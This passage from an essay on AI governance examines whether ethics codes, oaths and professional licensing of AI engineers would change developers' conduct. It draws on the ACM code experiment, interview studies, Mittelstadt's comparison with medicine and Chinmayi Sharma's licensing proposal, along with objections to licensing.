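In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to imagine being the new lead developer at a fictional company. About half read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the ACM code, saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. All participants then read 11 vignettes and chose one of two actions or "unsure" for each. Most vignettes came from a forum where programmers had asked for advice on matters such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers.

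The code made no statistically significant difference on any vignette, for students or professionals. One vignette resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars ran software that cut their emissions only during inspections. The paper's counts imply that these numbers were willing to write such software:

| Group | Saw the code | Did not see the code |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 5 of 29 (17%) | 7 of 34 (21%) |
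| Professionals | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) |

The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. By a rough calculation, a sample of 105 could reliably detect only a shift of about 25 percentage points or more on a single vignette. In the vignette about reporting a problem, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first answer, compared with 59% of the others, and a gap of that size could be chance. The comparison group had also just read that their company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared the code with a general appeal to ethics rather than with nothing. Participants also only said what they would do in an imaginary job, where refusing had no consequences for them.

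Knowing about a real case seemed to matter more. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story said they would write the software, while 12 of the other 44 did. Students who follow such news may differ from the rest in other ways, or may have guessed which answer the researchers hoped for. But an AI company could easily test this by teaching some staff about the Hugging Face break-in and giving others a list of principles.

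Studies in other fields have had mixed results. Mittelstadt cites a 2010 meta-analysis by Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, which found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only when organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them. According to NC State (2018), Murphy-Hill still thought it admirable for ACM to keep its code up to date, but asked what else the profession could do.

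TIME's *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here’s What It Should Say* proposes a "Hinton Oath" and compares it to the white-coat ceremony for new medical students. In an older proposal, technologists would sign an oath publicly and receive a digital badge for their online profiles. John Nosta, an adviser to Google Health, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that an oath seemed "more of a 'feel good' tactic than a practical solution". McNamara and her colleagues' experiment can't show whether he is right, because a public promise may affect people more than a page they have skimmed. But an oath without penalties would be as easy to abandon as the companies' voluntary commitments.

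### What AI developers did about their worries

A small interview study suggests why good intentions often fail to change practice. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with six people at five companies that developed AI. All six said that taking ethics into account was useful for their organisation, but all six also said that their development practices didn't do so. One chief technology officer avoided the word "ethics" because everyone understood it differently and could decide that it didn't apply to them.

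The paper concluded that regulation makes developers more aware of ethical issues and forces them to consider them. But a development lead at a healthcare company said that strict regulations already settled most such questions, and that the company thought about ethics even less because the rules were so clear. Regulation may therefore ensure good conduct on the dangers it covers while leaving staff less alert to new ones, which is a serious drawback when models develop abilities that nobody planned.

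In the other study, *Implementing Ethics in AI* (Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson, 2019), eight people described their work on three healthcare prototypes. None of the project teams had discussed how their system might affect people. The developers of a tool for diagnosing memory illnesses thought it was enough to tell users that the tool did not make the formal diagnosis. Individual developers could think of possible harms, but had no method for analysing or addressing them. They did act on programming errors and data security, for which they had established procedures. The only team that made sure it understood how its algorithms worked was the one whose project formally required it.

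Fourteen interviews are weak evidence about today's largest AI companies, which employ whole safety teams. But the interviews fit the meta-analysis, since developers acted when they had a procedure to follow or a requirement to meet. An instruction to avoid harm would probably help the engineer at the nine-person firm less than a rule that she must test the flaw-finding model on five named infusion pumps before anyone licenses it.

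### Why medical ethics has more force

Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine explains why such rules are scarce in AI. AI development lacks medicine's shared aims, settled norms and accountability. It also lacks proven methods for turning principles into practice, which is the biggest gap for someone who wants to follow a code. Hospitals have ethics committees and many past cases to draw on, so a doctor rarely has to reason from a principle such as "do no harm". The American Medical Association has revised its code since 1847 and now gives detailed opinions on particular practices. An AI developer has to decide alone what a word like "fairness" requires, and two developers can sincerely reach opposite answers. Mittelstadt cited a survey that found at least 84 initiatives publishing AI principles, and warned that their apparent agreement hid deep disagreements.

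This problem is less severe for dangerous capabilities than for AI in general. People disagree about what makes a hiring system fair, but hardly anyone thinks a public chatbot should help a customer make a nerve agent. A narrow code on severe harms could therefore be more specific than the ones Mittelstadt criticised. Its drafters would still have to settle harder questions, such as how much testing is enough and when defenders' needs justify a release.

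Medicine is also an imperfect precedent. Mittelstadt acknowledged that medical standards had not entirely prevented negligence, and that some of the most important ones followed atrocities, including Nazi experiments on prisoners and the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated.

Mittelstadt suggested licensing developers, beginning with those who build high-risk systems such as facial recognition for the police. But he also wanted AI ethics to focus on businesses and organisations, because employers will always limit what their developers can do. A code that addresses only individuals encourages people to blame engineers when the business model is at fault. If the nine-person firm could stay solvent only by selling copies of its model to anyone who asked, training its engineer in ethics would not make the business safe.

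### Whether a shared code would let people refuse

*The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* gives a reason to begin with individuals anyway. A developer who refuses to do something harmful may lose her job to someone less scrupulous. Her refusal then hurts her without helping the public, so most people in her position will do what they are told. Hiring an ethicist doesn't solve the problem, because the ethicist is also an employee.

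The paper proposes making AI development a single profession with one binding code. Anyone working on medium- or high-risk systems would need a licence, and could lose it for unethical work even if an employer had demanded it. National organisations would keep registers of developers and maintain the code. Every possible replacement would be bound by the same code, so an employer would gain little by firing someone who refused unethical work. The paper argues that companies would benefit too. If nobody could hire people for unethical work, a careful company would not have to fear that a careless rival would do it instead.

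This argument assumes that the code covers nearly everyone able to do the work, that they agree on what it forbids, and that they believe they will lose their licences if they break it. A few exceptions could defeat the argument. Suppose that 50 licensed engineers could carry out a forbidden task, and each independently has a 2% chance of being willing. If the task needs only one person, the company has a 64% chance of finding someone. If it needs five, the chance falls to about 0.3%. A shared code would therefore do much more to stop a company from building a dangerous model, which takes a team, than to stop it from publishing one that already exists, which one person can do.

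The paper proposes common core values and national certification, but a company could move the work to a country without a register. It could also give some of the work to AI systems, which hold no licence that could be revoked. Anthropic's safety policy already provides for models that could replace its entire research staff. The paper admits that professional codes might have less effect than its authors believe.

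Peer pressure might have some of the same effects as a licence. Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, argued this in an interview, Stanford HAI's *Rob Reich* (2022), using the gene-editing tool CRISPR as his example. Jennifer Doudna, one of its inventors, helped bring together biomedical researchers, who adopted a moratorium on editing human eggs, sperm and embryos. When a scientist edited embryos anyway, his peers shut him out of professional meetings, journals refused his work, and the Chinese government eventually imprisoned him. Reich said almost nobody could name an AI scientist who had been similarly excluded because of a model.

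He thought codes written by single companies achieved little, because the same bad practice could continue elsewhere. He wanted prominent AI scientists to speak up for a shared code, with outside audits and review boards to support it. Stanford was already trying a version of this by requiring an ethics review of projects that sought certain research grants. A funder can easily enforce such a rule by withholding the money until the researchers respond.

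The CRISPR case supports Reich only in part. The moratorium did not stop the scientist, and a government rather than his colleagues imprisoned him. Excluding him may have deterred others, but excluding a developer after an open release of model weights would come too late to protect anyone from that model. Peer pressure can still work before a release, as it did with Connor Leahy's copy of GPT-2, but it would probably fail with someone who cared only about money.

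### Sharma's proposal for a licence

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, made the most detailed proposal for licensing. She would require engineers who build commercial AI products to hold a licence. She pointed to the hundreds of AI tools that developers rushed out in 2020 to help doctors with COVID-19. One review of 62 models for diagnosing the disease or predicting its course found none fit for clinical use. Sharma argued that engineers would hesitate to sell such products to hospitals if they could lose their livelihood over basic errors.

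Under Sharma's proposal, Congress would create a federal licensing body, with both engineers and members of the public on its board. The board would decide which tasks count as AI engineering, such as whether testing a model counts. It could create several kinds of licence and change the boundaries as the field developed. It would also work with professional associations to set detailed technical and ethical standards. Sharma would pattern these standards on the manual American psychiatrists use for diagnosis, one edition of which took thousands of experts six years to prepare.

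Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer to the board, which would investigate and impose a penalty. People harmed by a system could also sue the engineer for malpractice, but she would have a defence if she had followed a method that responsible experts supported.

Sharma's answer to the problem of large teams comes from the 1981 collapse of a walkway in a Kansas City hotel, which killed 114 people. One engineer argued that each member of the design team was responsible only for their own part. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers ruled that whoever puts their seal on the final design is responsible for all of it. Sharma would apply the same rule to whoever gives final approval to an AI product. That person would have a strong reason to ask what everyone else had done, even if nobody fully understood the system.

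Her proposal would exempt academic research and open-source work, though she accepted that regulating them in other ways might be justified. This leaves a large gap for dangerous releases. The founders of the nine-person firm would need licences to sell access to their model, but perhaps not to post its weights online for free, which would be far harder to reverse. Leahy and the two students at Brown would not have needed licences either. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to prevent shoddy products, because research seldom reaches patients directly. But a licence meant to prevent severe harm should cover any release of a model with specified dangerous capabilities, paid or free.

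In the interview *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers* (Gosier, October 2026), Sharma stressed that a profession would let engineers dissent without resigning. Its association would set standards, investigate complaints and protect its members. She also said that professionalisation was "not a quick fix", and that engineers first needed to meet freely and share what they knew. That may be difficult now, if OpenAI's staff are as afraid of talking to outside groups as Korbak said.

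### Objections to licensing

AI developers include programmers, statisticians, linguists and doctors, some of whom already belong to other professions. A law that licensed all of them would be far too broad, and a narrower one would tempt companies to change people's job titles to avoid it. Leaving the definition to a board, as Sharma suggests, makes it easier to update but no easier to write. Licensing an act would be simpler than licensing an occupation. A law could require a licensed engineer's signature before anyone releases a model that passes a specified test of dangerous capability. This rule would apply whatever job titles a company gave its other staff.

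Bryan Choi, a law professor who has written about treating software developers as professionals, doubted that AI was ready for a professional standard of care, because the field was young and its experts disagreed. Sharma replied that these were reasons to professionalise it. In an interview with Fordham, she added that a professional standard allows for several schools of thought, as long as each has scientific support. This protects honest engineers, but it would make malpractice suits a weaker check on releases. Respected researchers disagree about open weights, so an engineer who approved a disastrous open release could probably find an expert to defend her. The standard also depends partly on what engineers customarily do. If every company tests for only four days, that may become the standard. A board would need to set some minimum rules itself, including on testing time.

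Licences can also protect the people who already have them. Sharma called this the biggest criticism of her paper, since a board of practitioners has a reason to keep newcomers out and be lenient with colleagues. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled against North Carolina's dentist-controlled dental board, which had tried to stop non-dentists from whitening teeth. Sharma suggested barring board members from practising while they serve, or drawing half of them from other disciplines. She also argued that licensing engineers rather than companies helps competition, because an engineer can take her licence with her and start a rival firm.

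That reply is fairly convincing for a small company. The nine-person firm could manage with one or two licensed engineers, which would disrupt it much less than hosting six evaluators for four months. The greater danger is that the largest AI companies would influence the standards. *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* warned that these companies might "support" the organisations that write the codes in order to shape the content. To reduce that risk, the board could publish its drafts, disclose who paid for the work on them, and limit how many of its members had recently worked for the same company.

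Licensing might also drive work abroad. Sharma told Fordham that she did not expect licensing to hold back research, and that she was content for fewer products to reach the market. But in October she acknowledged that the United States would not slow down unless competing countries did too, and that comparably powerful models were coming out of China. A country can require a licensed signature for any model sold to its hospitals and banks, even if the developer is foreign, just as it can require approval for imported medicines. But it can't enforce that requirement on weights that anyone can download from a foreign website, a limit that also applies to a national veto on releases.

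The most damaging objection is that executives, not engineers, decide on releases. McNamara and colleagues noted that Volkswagen's engineers raised objections to the emissions software with their managers but did not report it to the authorities. Two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face break-in, and a licence would not have made the executives listen.

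It might only have raised the cost of ignoring the warning. Sharma compared an AI company to a hospital, which can't order a doctor to see so many patients that the doctor commits malpractice. She expected employers to pay for their engineers' malpractice insurance and so to avoid asking for work that could lead to a claim. But insurance may cost a company with a leading model very little compared with the revenue from an early launch. And if one engineer refused to sign, managers could ask others until someone agreed.

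A licensing law could make that harder by requiring the company to report every refusal to the board and to get a second signature from a licensed engineer outside the company. The law would also have to bind executives. At the nine-person firm, the founders are engineers who would hold licences themselves and could lose them for forcing a dangerous sale. At a large company, the chief executive may have no licence to lose. Unless the law punished the company and the managers who overrode a refusal, the engineer would take the blame for someone else's decision.
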